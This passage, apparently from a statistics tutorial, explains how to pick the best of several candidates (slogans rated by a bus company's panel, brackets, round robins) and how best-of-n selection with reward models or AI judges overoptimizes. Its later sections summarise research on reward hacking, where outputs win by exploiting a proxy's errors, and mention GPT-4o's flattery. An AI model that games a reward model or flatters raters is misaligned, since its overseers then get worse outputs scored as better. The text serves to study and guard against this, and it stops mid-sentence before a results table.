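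Crop researchers face the same trade-off between testing more varieties and planting more plots of each. *Optimal Replication in Selection Experiments* (1996) gives tables for finding the best balance and reports that, even with that balance, the value of a selection experiment rises only logarithmically with its size. Similarly, the bus company's best gain is 1.39 points with 80 ratings and would be about 1.61 with 160 and about 1.83 with 320, so each doubling adds roughly 0.22 points.

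The best number of raters rises slowly with the budget, from four for 80 ratings to about five for 160 and about six for 320, so most of the extra money should go on rating more slogans. This advice depends on the bus company's variances and concerns only the gain, not the inflation. With five raters, the expected inflation would rise from 0.89 points for 16 slogans to 1.19 for 64.

### When the assumptions fail

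The formulas require that true quality and error follow bell curves, that the candidates are independent of one another, and that the raters are a random sample of the target audience.

The first requirement affects how large the inflation is more than whether it exists. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that, on average, the winner's score is either too high or exactly right, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The proof compares the winning slogan with the truly best one. The winner's score is at least as high, because it won, and its true quality is no higher, so its score overestimates its quality by at least as much. The panel's scores don't affect which slogan is truly best, so that slogan's error averages zero, and the winner's error must average zero or more.

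The error in an average of five ratings usually follows a bell curve closely enough for a rough calculation. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are much more common than on a bell curve, the calculated gain can be far too high.

Candidates from one language model often resemble one another, so their scores may share errors. Smith and Winkler show the effect of this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is half a point too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the two estimates are equal, and the average overestimate is zero.

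If all sixteen of the bus company's slogans are puns, an employee who loves puns will overrate all of them. This counts as leniency in the trial, which is not part of E, and it doesn't increase the winner's lead. The winner's score may still be too high, however, because a panel with several pun-lovers will overrate the whole batch. The inflation formula covers only the overestimate that comes from choosing the top slogan, so the company should allow separately for the panel's leniency.

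Near-duplicates require a different correction. If the sixteen slogans were eight pairs that differed only by a comma, and the raters gave both slogans in each pair the same marks, the company would have only eight independent draws and should use 1.42 for k(n) instead of 1.77. The expected gain would be 1.11 and the inflation 0.72. The winner's score would be a little more trustworthy, but the company would have used half of its ratings on slogans that added nothing to its choice. Most real batches fall between these extremes, so counting every candidate as independent usually overstates both the gain and the inflation.

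Choosing raters who are unlike the audience does more damage, because adding raters, the usual remedy, then works poorly. Suppose half of the variance that the company attributed to true quality actually comes from a taste that its employees share and passengers don't. With five employees, the expected gain would be 0.69 points instead of 1.37, and inflation would be 1.58 instead of 0.89. With thirty employees, the company would calculate an expected inflation of 0.18, but it would actually be 1.02.

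The last row of the budget table has a further problem. If the average slogan scores 6.0, an expected lead of 5.00 would give the winner 11 on a scale that stops at 10. In practice, about four of the eighty slogans would tie on 10, and the company would have to pick one of them at random. The gain would be lower than the table shows because the single rater could not distinguish a very good slogan from a superb one. Inflation would also be lower because the winner's score could not exceed 10.

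A ceiling can also matter with a larger panel if the candidates are good. If the slogans averaged 8.5, none could score more than 1.5 points above the average, although the formula for five raters predicts a lead of 2.27. Errors near the top would be smaller than the trial's average error, and most would be downward, because a rater who loves an excellent slogan can hardly score it higher than everyone else does. The winner's score would be inflated by less than the company had calculated, but several slogans would have almost the same score, and the company would have little basis for choosing among them. It could ask raters to reserve 10 for the best slogan they can imagine, which would leave more room at the top, or ask them to compare the leading slogans directly.

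## Choosing between ratings, a bracket and a round robin

If the bus company's employees vote on pairs of slogans instead of rating each slogan separately, the company has to decide which pairs to show.

A bracket of n slogans takes n − 1 matches. A round robin pairs every slogan with every other slogan once, which takes n(n − 1)/2 matches, and the slogan with the most votes wins. Double elimination and the Swiss system fall between the two. In double elimination, a slogan moves to a second bracket after its first loss and drops out after its second. In the Swiss system, no slogan drops out. Each round pairs slogans with similar records, and the slogan with the best record after a fixed number of rounds wins.

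| Format | Matches for 16 slogans | Judgments from five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | none | 80 |
| Bracket | 15 | 75 |
| Double elimination | 30 or 31 | 150 or 155 |
| Swiss, four rounds | 32 | 160 |
| Round robin | 120 | 600 |

A bracket takes about as many judgments as rating does, but each vote requires a rater to look at two candidates. This hardly matters with slogans, but with two-minute videos it would nearly double the raters' work.

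### Turning votes into scores

The Bradley-Terry model converts votes on pairs into a score for each candidate. It gives every candidate a positive number, its strength, and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring candidate i to candidate j is

strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

A slogan with a strength of 13 would therefore get 65% of the votes against one with a strength of 7. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 26 and 14 would give the same result.

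To find the strengths, a program starts with equal values and uses them to calculate how many votes each slogan should have received in its matches. It raises the strength of slogans that received more votes than calculated, lowers the strength of those that received fewer, and repeats until the calculated and actual totals agree. Suppose five raters prefer slogan A to B by 3 votes to 2, A to C by 4 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 2. The strengths are then 1.78 for A, 1 for B and 0.56 for C. These give A an expected 64% of the votes against B and 76% against C, which add up to the seven votes A actually won.

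When every pair has received the same number of votes, as here, the strengths always rank the candidates in the same order as their vote totals. The company needs the model only if its slogans have faced different opponents, as they do in a bracket or a Swiss tournament.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes several limits of such models. A candidate that wins every comparison gets an infinite estimated strength. This would happen to the winner of any bracket if the company recorded only who won each match, so it should keep the individual votes. Statisticians also have methods for keeping extreme estimates finite. Votes from the same person are not independent, and the same is true of ratings.

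Comparisons also cannot show whether any of the slogans is good. As Cattelan points out, two people can vote identically even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. The bus company could enter its old slogan as a seventeenth candidate, which would at least show whether raters prefer the new ones.

Choosing the pairs during the contest can also make the results look more reliable than they are. Schools sometimes grade essays by having judges compare pairs that a program has matched for similar apparent quality. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that this method can produce a reported reliability above 0.8 even when the judgments are random. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that Swiss tournaments can greatly increase the same kind of bias and that current corrections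 do not remove it. One likely reason is that a candidate with a lucky early win then meets other early winners, so few later votes compare it with the candidates it was wrongly placed above.

### An unbeaten record proves little

Winning every match in a bracket doesn't by itself show that a slogan is better than the others. Even if the sixteen slogans were identical and every rater voted by tossing a coin, one slogan would still win four matches in a row.

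The champion of a bracket will also seem to have won its matches comfortably, even if every vote was a coin toss. With five raters, the winner of a match must have three, four or five votes, and coin tosses produce these results 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25% of the time. The winner therefore gets 3.44 votes on average, or 69% of the total. The average share is 75% with three raters and 60% with fifteen. With five raters, about a quarter of champions chosen this way would collect at least 15 of the 20 votes cast in their four matches.

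An unbeaten record in a round robin is much better evidence against pure luck. If every match were a coin toss, the chance that any of the sixteen slogans would win all fifteen of its matches would be about 1 in 2,000. The record still doesn't show whether passengers will like the slogan or whether it just suits the panel.

### Whether the best slogan survives

Suppose one slogan is the best, and each rater has a 65% chance of preferring it to any rival. With the bus company's variances, its true quality is then about one point higher than theirs. If five new raters judge each match, the best slogan gets at least three votes 76.5% of the time. It has to win four matches, so its chance of winning the bracket is 0.765⁴, or 34%. With fifteen new raters per match, it wins each match 89% of the time and the bracket 62% of the time.

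A one-point lead over every rival is also larger than usual. In a typical batch of sixteen, the bus company's best slogan would be only about half a point better than the runner-up, and about 57% of passengers would prefer it to the runner-up. But losing the best slogan would then matter less, because the runner-up is nearly as good.

The multiplication is valid only if each match has new raters. If the same five employees judge the whole bracket, their taste affects every round. A slogan they dislike will probably lose early, and one they love will probably keep winning, so four victories are not four separate pieces of evidence. Later opponents are also harder to beat, since a slogan reaches the semi-final by pleasing the same five people.

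In a simplified case with no rating noise, raters differ from the audience only in taste, and the slogan with the higher average liking wins each match. If five new raters judged each match, the best slogan would win 81% of its matches and 42% of brackets. If one panel judged every match, its favourite would always win the bracket, and the best slogan would be that favourite only 33% of the time.

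Sorting researchers also distinguish between errors that change when a comparison is repeated and errors that persist. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) considers a list in which every pair is compared once, each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong, and repeating it would give the same answer. No method can then be expected to recover the true order of a long list, because only one unreliable comparison separates each item from its neighbour. However, the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons is very likely to be close to the true one. The average distance between an item's place in that order and its true place does not grow with the length of the list, and the largest distance grows only logarithmically. If repeated comparisons gave fresh answers, a modest number of repeats per pair would be enough to recover the whole order.

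Rematches are therefore nearly useless for a panel with settled tastes, and the company learns more from matches between new pairs. But the reassuring part of the result holds only if errors in different pairs are unrelated, or at least if each comparison is more likely right than wrong regardless of how the others turned out. Rater taste breaks this condition, because if the dispatcher loves one pun, he will favour it in all fifteen of its matches.

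### When the draw decides the winner

Majority votes can also go round in a circle, even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose a panel of three has to choose between a pun, a rhyme and a plain promise of punctuality:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Pun | Rhyme | Promise |
| Accountant | Rhyme | Promise | Pun |
| Mechanic | Promise | Pun | Rhyme |

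The pun beats the rhyme by two votes to one, the rhyme beats the promise, and the promise beats the pun. If the pun and the rhyme meet first, the pun wins and then loses to the promise, but if the rhyme and the promise meet first, the pun wins the final. Whichever slogan sits out the first match wins the tournament, so the person who makes the draw decides the winner, perhaps without knowing it.

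In a round robin, the company would see that each slogan had won one match and lost one. Ratings could break the tie by showing how strongly people feel. If the dispatcher gave the pun a 9 and the others had only mild preferences, the pun would probably have the highest average, but then one person's strong preference would decide the result for everyone.

If three people ranked three slogans at random, their majority votes would form a cycle one time in eighteen. Sixteen slogans contain 560 sets of three, so random rankings would produce about 31 cycles. Raters who share some tastes will produce fewer. A single judge can also be inconsistent. When Guan and Du checked the AI judges in their tournaments, each judge's preferences formed a consistent order in 89% to 98% of sets of three.

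### Evidence from crowds and simulations

An early experiment with online workers shows both the promise and the danger of selecting by comparison. In *When Majority Voting Fails*, Sun and Dance (2012) asked thirty workers to translate each of five Chinese idioms into English. For every idiom, more than 85% of the translations were wrong, including the most common one. They then put the six distinct answers for one idiom into a pool, repeatedly drew two at random, asked a worker to choose the better one, and copied it into a new pool of thirty. The correct translation started as a minority answer and clearly dominated the pool within five rounds.

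Unlike a bracket, this method allowed a wrong answer to lose many times before it disappeared. It worked because the workers could recognise a good translation, even though few of them could write one. Sun and Dance collected 1,273 more comparisons on a translation and three puzzles, showing workers two, three or four answers at a time. The workers tended to prefer the right answer in only 5 of the 12 combinations of task and number of answers shown. In the other seven, collecting more votes would have made a wrong answer more certain to win.

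*The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2021) simulated a million tournaments of 32 players, whose true order was known, under each of six assumptions about how often the stronger player wins. For the same number of matches, the Swiss system was best at ranking all the players, but a knockout was about as good at picking the winner. Playing each knockout match three times reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs by less than 8%, even though chance affected each replay independently, which would not be true of a panel repeating its own vote. Seeding, which keeps the strongest players apart in early rounds, improved the results by at most 3% when the organiser had realistic information, so the bus company would lose little by drawing its matches at random.

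*Tournament design* (2024), a review of the field, reports that earlier studies found the Swiss system rather weak at recovering the true ranking. It also notes that adding a knockout stage after a round robin can make the result less certain. A company that has already paid for 120 round-robin matches should therefore choose the winner from those results rather than from a final, although sports organisers may welcome the suspense.

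Guan and Du compared formats using AI judges, with eight candidate answers per problem and five votes per match. One task asked for a legal move in a chess game, so each answer was either right or wrong. With answers written by GPT-5.2, accuracy over 300 problems was:

| Method of choosing | Matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 0 | 57.3% |
| Bracket | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
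| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Round robin | 28 | 75.7% |

No method could have scored above 80%, because none of the eight answers was correct for the remaining problems. Guan and Du conclude that a bracket captures most of the available information, and it achieved more than half of the possible improvement. But the round robin achieved about four-fifths of it, so the format mattered more than their conclusion suggests. In a second task, choosing the best move, the bracket did better than both Swiss and double elimination with one model's answers and worse than both with another's.

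The draw made little difference. Five random draws gave accuracies between 68.7% and 71.3% on the first task. The range was narrow mostly because a problem often had several correct answers, so an unlucky draw for one left the others in the contest. The judges were also unusually good, choosing the correct answer in 88% of matches against an incorrect one. A short format is riskier for an office panel that chooses the better slogan 76% of the time.

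Asking the same AI judge more often helped only slightly. On the legal-move task, one general question per match gave 59.3%, and asking it five times gave 61.7%. Five questions about different aspects, such as logic and factual accuracy, gave 70.0%. This is expected if the judge's errors mostly recur when the same question is repeated. The judges also favoured answers based on their position. With GPT-5.2's answers, they chose the first one shown only 32% to 36% of the time, so Guan and Du asked every question in both orders. An organiser with human raters can show each pair in one order to half the raters and in the reverse order to the rest.

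Ratings and comparisons can also be combined. Goldberger and Rudi's *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) simulates an organiser who chooses the best one or more of 10 to 160 items and can buy either a thumbs-up-or-down rating or a comparison. The program used the answers so far to pick each new question. It spent most of the first half of the budget on ratings, to find the promising items, and then increasingly compared items near the cut-off.

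Using ratings alone led to worse final choices, with 1.34 to 15.9 times as much regret as mixing ratings and comparisons. Using comparisons alone was about as good as the mixture when a comparison used twice as much of the budget as a rating, but the mixture was clearly better when it used three times as much. A simple rule that used half the budget on ratings and the rest on comparisons had regret within 29% of the full method's in all 24 cases, and slightly lower regret in two of them.

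These results exaggerate the weakness of ordinary ratings. A thumbs-up cannot distinguish a good slogan from a superb one, but a mark out of ten can. Goldberger and Rudi also assumed that ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. Their simulated errors were independent from one question to the next, so a panel of five whose tastes persist would gain less from the extra comparisons.

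### What speaks for each format

The bus company can compare the formats by returning to the case of one slogan that is about a point better than fifteen equal rivals. Assume that raters vote for whichever slogan they would have rated higher at that moment. The chances of choosing the best slogan are then roughly as follows:

| Format | Judgments | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 80 | 5 | 33% |
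| Bracket, new raters in each match | 75 | 75 | 34% |
| Ratings | 592 | 37 | 92% |
| Bracket, new raters in each match | 585 | 585 | 89% |
| Round robin, new raters for each pair | 600 | 600 | 81% |
| Round robin, one panel | 600 | 5 | 41% at most |

Ratings do well here because they record how much better one slogan seems than another. When five people rate two slogans, the better one has the higher average 81% of the time, compared with 76% for a majority vote. Comparing slogans side by side may reduce rating noise, but even removing all of it would only raise the majority vote's accuracy to 81%. The company can also use ratings to estimate inflation with the formulas it already has. Ratings are the best default for a small panel that can judge every candidate, but most of their advantage disappears if everyone gives every slogan a 7 or an 8.

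A bracket suits an organiser who can reach many people but ask each for only one vote, such as a company with a busy website. It is also reasonable when people find candidates hard to score but easy to compare, and when only the winner matters. The organiser should draw the matches at random, use new raters in every match and treat the winner's unbeaten record as a normal result of the format.

A round robin is an inefficient way to find one winner among sixteen candidates, because 105 of the 120 matches do not involve the best slogan. It is more useful when the organiser wants a full ranking or needs to know whether the votes form a cycle. The Swiss system gives a good ranking from far fewer votes, but its scores and reliability figures can look much better than they should.

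A round robin takes few votes when there are only a few candidates. The bus company could have all sixteen slogans rated and then hold a round robin among the top four, which takes six matches, or 30 votes if five people vote on each match. Passengers would be better voters in the round robin than the same employees, whose tastes have already shaped the ratings.

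## How hard to select when a trained model stands in for the raters

Five employees can rate sixteen slogans in a few minutes. But a language model can write ten thousand slogans, and at ten seconds each, every employee would need 28 hours to rate them all. An organiser with that many candidates usually has a program score them.

The program may be a reward model, which learns from human judgments to predict which output people will prefer. The employees compare some pairs of slogans, and training adjusts the model until it usually scores the preferred slogan in each pair higher. The program may instead be an AI judge, a general-purpose language model that the organiser instructs to rate or compare outputs. Either way, scoring one more slogan costs the company almost nothing, so it can make n as large as it likes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey,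 warns that a larger n also makes it easier to find outputs that score well because of the model's errors.

### What the model learns from the panel

Rating noise mostly cancels out over many comparisons, but a taste that the panel shares does not, and the model learns it as if it were quality. If the employees on the panel love puns, the model will overrate puns among thousands of slogans that no employee has read.

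The model also makes its own mistakes. If longer slogans usually won in the training pairs because they said more, it may learn to reward length and give its highest score to a slogan too long to fit on a bus. An AI judge does not learn the office's tastes, but it has its own biases.

Experiments often simulate only random label noise, the least harmful of these errors. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained some reward models on comparisons with 25% label noise to simulate disagreement between raters. Such noise can largely cancel out over the 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons they used.

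### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 era. Tracking true quality as n grows takes an enormous number of human judgments, so they replaced the humans with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and defined true quality as its score.

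The gold model scored both responses in each of 100,000 pairs and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote many responses to each prompt, a proxy selected the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that response.

As n grew, the winner's proxy score kept rising. Its gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, which is overoptimization.

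One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 responses, it picked a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary erratically, and the gold score's smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

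Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, and the improvement with size was smooth enough to predict. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons clearly helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 hardly did.

That is discouraging for a small panel, because a full round robin of sixteen slogans with five voters produces only 600 votes on 120 pairs. Newer models may learn from fewer examples, but a company with so few votes would probably do better to use an AI judge or an existing reward model than to train its own.

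### Measuring the strength of selection

Gao and colleagues measured how hard they were selecting by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much the selected outputs differ from the generator's usual outputs. For best-of-n, this divergence depends only on n.

To calculate it, rank all the outputs the generator could produce by their proxy score, and let u be the share of outputs that a given one beats. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The winner of n draws lands at rank u with a likelihood n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as high. With sixteen draws, an output at the very top is therefore 16 times as likely to be used as it would be without selection, and an output in the middle is about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio among winners. The average of log u among winners is −1/n, so

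KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, which is 1.35. They found that the average gold score, measured from its level without selection, closely followed

gain = d(a − bd)

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The term ad is the benefit of selecting harder, and bd² is a loss that is small at first but grows faster. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the peak lies at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. (One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the peak score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) At twice that distance the gain is back to zero.

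Suppose a company's reward model happened to reach its peak at sixteen candidates. The formula would then give:

| Candidates, n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 83% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 100% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 90% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 37% |
| 4,000 | 7.29 | 2.70 | 1% |

The peak is broad because d grows slowly with n. Here, a company that used four times the best number of candidates, or a quarter of it, would lose less than a fifth of the possible gain. Using hundreds of times the best number would lose nearly all of it.

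Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve in their setting. But a and b must be measured for each reward model, so the bus company cannot find its own peak from the formula alone.

Some evidence also comes from human raters. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries and optimized a summarizing model against it to varying degrees. Human raters preferred the lightly optimized summaries to the original ones. As optimization increased, their preference fell further below the reward model's prediction, and eventually summaries with higher predicted scores were worse. The decline is therefore not just a result of using one model to check another.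 But this test used reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself and can move its outputs much further from normal than best-of-n does.

### When true quality levels off and when it falls

The kind of errors in the scores determines whether more selection becomes harmful. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, the gain formula for panels applies, and true quality keeps rising with n, but ever more slowly. Gao and colleagues prove that a higher proxy score would then always mean a higher expected gold score. Because they saw the gold score fall, they conclude that their proxies must make other kinds of errors. They attribute these mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where the proxy's rules of thumb stop working.

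Rare but enormous errors can do the same damage. Imagine a reward model that scores 99% of slogans perfectly but gives the other 1% an undeserved bonus so large and variable that the slogan with the biggest bonus always wins. In a batch of four, there is a 96% chance that no slogan gets a bonus and the best one wins. In a batch of 200, the chance is 13%.

The table below compares the gain from this reward model with the gain from the bus company's panel of five. The standard deviation of true quality is 1 point, as in the company's trial. In the last column, the bonuses go to nonsensical slogans that are 2 points worse than the rest, and the gain is measured from the average ordinary slogan.

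| Candidates | Bell-curve errors (panel of five) | Rare huge errors, unrelated to quality | Rare huge errors, favouring bad slogans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.37 | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 1.82 | 1.23 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 2.14 | 0.37 | −1.36 |

Selecting too hard makes the winner no better than a random slogan if the huge errors are unrelated to quality, and much worse than a random one if they favour bad slogans. With sixteen candidates, selection still yields a substantial gain with all three kinds of error, so good results from a small batch do not show that a large one is safe.

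Heavy-tailed errors are also a problem in reinforcement learning, where developers often penalise KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point. Khalaf and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) as showing that overoptimization can occur despite this penalty.

### What this means for a live panel of five

A panel that reads every candidate is much less likely than a trained model to make huge errors. With five raters and a scale from 1 to 10, one employee can raise a slogan's average by at most 1.8 points, and the raters' tastes partly cancel out. If the bus company kept five raters for every slogan, it should expect diminishing returns from adding slogans, not a decline. This is an inference from the kind of errors panels make, since neither Gao and colleagues nor Stiennon and colleagues used a live panel to select.

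The inference could be wrong if most of the panel overrates the same unusual kind of output. This can happen with flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, or with a joke that is funny only the first time. A larger batch is more likely to contain such an output. The risk also grows if the company asks the language model for more slogans like the winner over many rounds, because the candidates then drift towards whatever these five people overrate.

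The smaller gain from spreading eighty ratings over eighty slogans is not overoptimization, and more ratings would cure it.

### A judge that agrees overall can still choose badly

Before relying on an AI judge, an organiser will probably check how well its scores match human ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how this check can mislead. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models, with four responses to each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores.

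When the study used GPT-5's scores to pick one response per prompt, its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect choices would have. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The overall correlation was high mainly because some prompts get better responses than others. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Recognising an easy prompt doesn't help to choose between four responses to it. A judge might likewise know that ice cream slogans are usually more popular than tax software slogans, but be useless at choosing between sixteen slogans for a bus company.

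Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| AI judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns nearly match, as the bell-curve formulas predict. When errors follow a bell curve, a judge's share of the possible gain equals its correlation with true quality among the candidates. This rule is a better guide than the study's own table of thresholds. The table implies that a correlation of 0.27 should bring more than 25% of the improvement, but GPT-5 achieved only 21%.

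Newer models now exist and may judge better. The reference scores came with the dataset, and the paper does not show that they are human votes, so a judge could do well by resembling whatever produced the scores.

Ties were part of GPT-5's problem. It used only about twenty different scores, so it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare responses directly, in a test with 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61%. But in small tests with a full round robin of four responses, comparisons did worse than scores (12% against 26% for GPT-4.1-mini, and 69% against 80% for GPT-5). An organiser should therefore try both methods on the actual task.

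The choice of test candidates matters just as much. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses, GPT-5's overall correlation jumped to 0.82, though the model was no better at choosing between good responses. The bus company should test a judge on the kind of slogans it will have to choose between, all written for the same brief.

### Remedies for overoptimization

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain mathematically why n can be too large. With too few candidates, the batch may not contain an excellent one, but the expected loss from this shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. However, best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely to be used, including the outputs that the reward model misjudges most. The average squared error among winners can therefore be up to n times the ordinary average, and the typical error up to √n times.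 With sixteen candidates, a typical error of 0.1 could become 0.4. This is a worst case, and errors that follow a bell curve grow far more slowly with n.

In their experiments, the effect of selection depended heavily on the reward model. A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, wrote 8,192 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and best-of-n selected among them. With the smallest of four reward models, accuracy was 5.6% lower than without selection. With the other three, in order of size, it was 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% higher.

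The paper's proposed remedy picks at random among answers that score above a cut-off, favouring higher scores, instead of always taking the top answer. This turned the loss with the smallest reward model into a gain of 0.9%. It did no better than ordinary best-of-n with the two largest models, so a cautious method is mainly useful when the scores are unreliable.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-n by how often people would prefer the chosen output to an ordinary one, instead of by its average quality, and reach a more favorable conclusion. They prove that no method can do much better by this measure than best-of-n with a well-chosen n, although too large an n still does harm.

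They also propose the simpler remedy of picking at random from a fixed top fraction. If sixteen is a safe number, the company could generate 160 slogans and pick one of the ten with the highest scores. Generating more slogans would then do no harm, but it would improve little on ordinary best-of-16, and the company would still have to find out that sixteen was safe.

Khalaf and colleagues tested a softer version of best-of-n, in which a higher score raises an output's chance of being picked but doesn't guarantee it. In a simulation where the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, the soft version gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n when there were around fifty or more candidates. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the right degree of caution depends on both how accurate the scores are and how they are distributed among the candidates.

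### How to choose n

The most direct way to choose n is to measure true quality on a sample. The bus company could generate 200 slogans, have the judge score them all, and ask a different passenger to rate each one. For each slogan, it then calculates u, the share of the other slogans that the judge scored lower. For any n, the winner's expected true quality is roughly the average of the passengers' ratings, with each rating weighted by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The company can calculate this for 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates from the same 200 ratings and see where it stops rising. Khalaf and colleagues' program, HedgeTune, uses the same weights to find the peak.

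The paper's theorem that the curve has at most one turning point requires a condition the paper omits: true quality must itself turn at most once as the proxy score rises. With a more erratic judge, quality could rise, fall and rise again, so the company should calculate the whole curve instead of stopping at the first dip.

The sample also limits how large an n the company can test. At n = 16, most of the weight falls on the top few slogans, so the 200 ratings give only as much information as about 24 equally weighted ones. At n = 64, they give as much as about six. The curve may then peak where it does by luck, which would be another winner's curse, this time in the choice of n.

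*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more cautious way to choose n, the number of candidates to select from. For each n, the method estimates the improvement over no selection and a lower confidence bound, which the true improvement probably exceeds. The bounds account for the comparison of several values of n. The method picks the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 (no selection) if no bound is above zero.

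In tests on school mathematics problems with one weak reward model, always selecting from 256 candidates often gave worse answers than no selection. The cautious rule for choosing the number of candidates, n, caused harm less often than picking the n with the highest estimate. In a simulation, the confidence interval was almost nine times as wide for 256 candidates as for eight, so justifying a large n takes far more evidence.

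An organiser who cannot afford such a sample should keep n small when a model makes the final choice. About 8 to 16 candidates is a reasonable starting point, because most of the gain comes at small n and the harm from bad scores usually appears at larger n. A rising proxy score does not justify increasing n further, because it rises whether or not the winners are getting better.

The bus company would do better to let the model make a shortlist and the panel choose from it. Suppose the company generates 256 slogans, an AI judge picks the top sixteen, and five raters score those. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.27 with true quality among the slogans, and its errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the panel's, the expected gain is about 1.8 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2.1. The panel alone, rating sixteen random slogans, would gain 1.37 points for the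 same eighty ratings. The company would still gain 1.37 if the judge's scores were pure noise, because the shortlist would then be no better than a random sixteen. The danger is a judge that favours bad slogans, so the company should add a few randomly chosen slogans to the shortlist, without telling the raters which they are, and check that the judge's picks score higher.

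## When to bring in new raters

A panel often judges more than once. Suppose the bus company likes its winning slogan but finds it too long. It asks the language model for sixteen rewrites, has the same five employees rate them, keeps the best, and repeats the process. Each round can improve the slogan, but it can also fit the slogan more closely to those five employees' tastes.

### Revising for the same panel

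Rewrites of one slogan resemble one another, so suppose their true quality and the employees' taste for them vary half as much as among unrelated slogans, which gives variances of 0.25 and 0.5625. Rating noise still has a variance of 1. With sixteen rewrites and five raters, each round raises true quality by 0.59 points on average. Taste inflates the winner's score by a further 0.26 points, and noise by 0.47.

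The noise doesn't build up over the rounds, because the employees rate each set of rewrites afresh, but the effect of their taste does, because a rewrite of a pun is usually still a pun and the same people still love it. Three rounds with the same panel would raise an ordinary slogan's true quality from 6.0 to about 7.8, and the panel would score it 9.0. With a new panel of five each round, the true quality would also reach about 7.8, but the last panel would score the slogan 8.5.

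In this calculation, new raters make the score more accurate but don't improve the slogan, because each new panel's tastes distort its choice as much as the old panel's would have. New raters would also improve the slogan if passengers enjoyed one pun but disliked three. A single panel of pun-lovers would keep choosing slogans with more puns after the added puns had started to make them worse, while a series of different panels would probably return to slogans with fewer.

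### An experiment with test questions instead of raters

Hu and Tang studied repeated selection in self-improving AI systems, using test questions in place of raters. The language model started with a one-sentence instruction. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers showed it some of its mistakes, and it wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The researchers then compared the final instruction's score on that set with its accuracy on 600 questions that had played no part in the selection.

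They fixed their hypotheses for the main study in advance and ran each combination eight times. The results, in percentage points, were:

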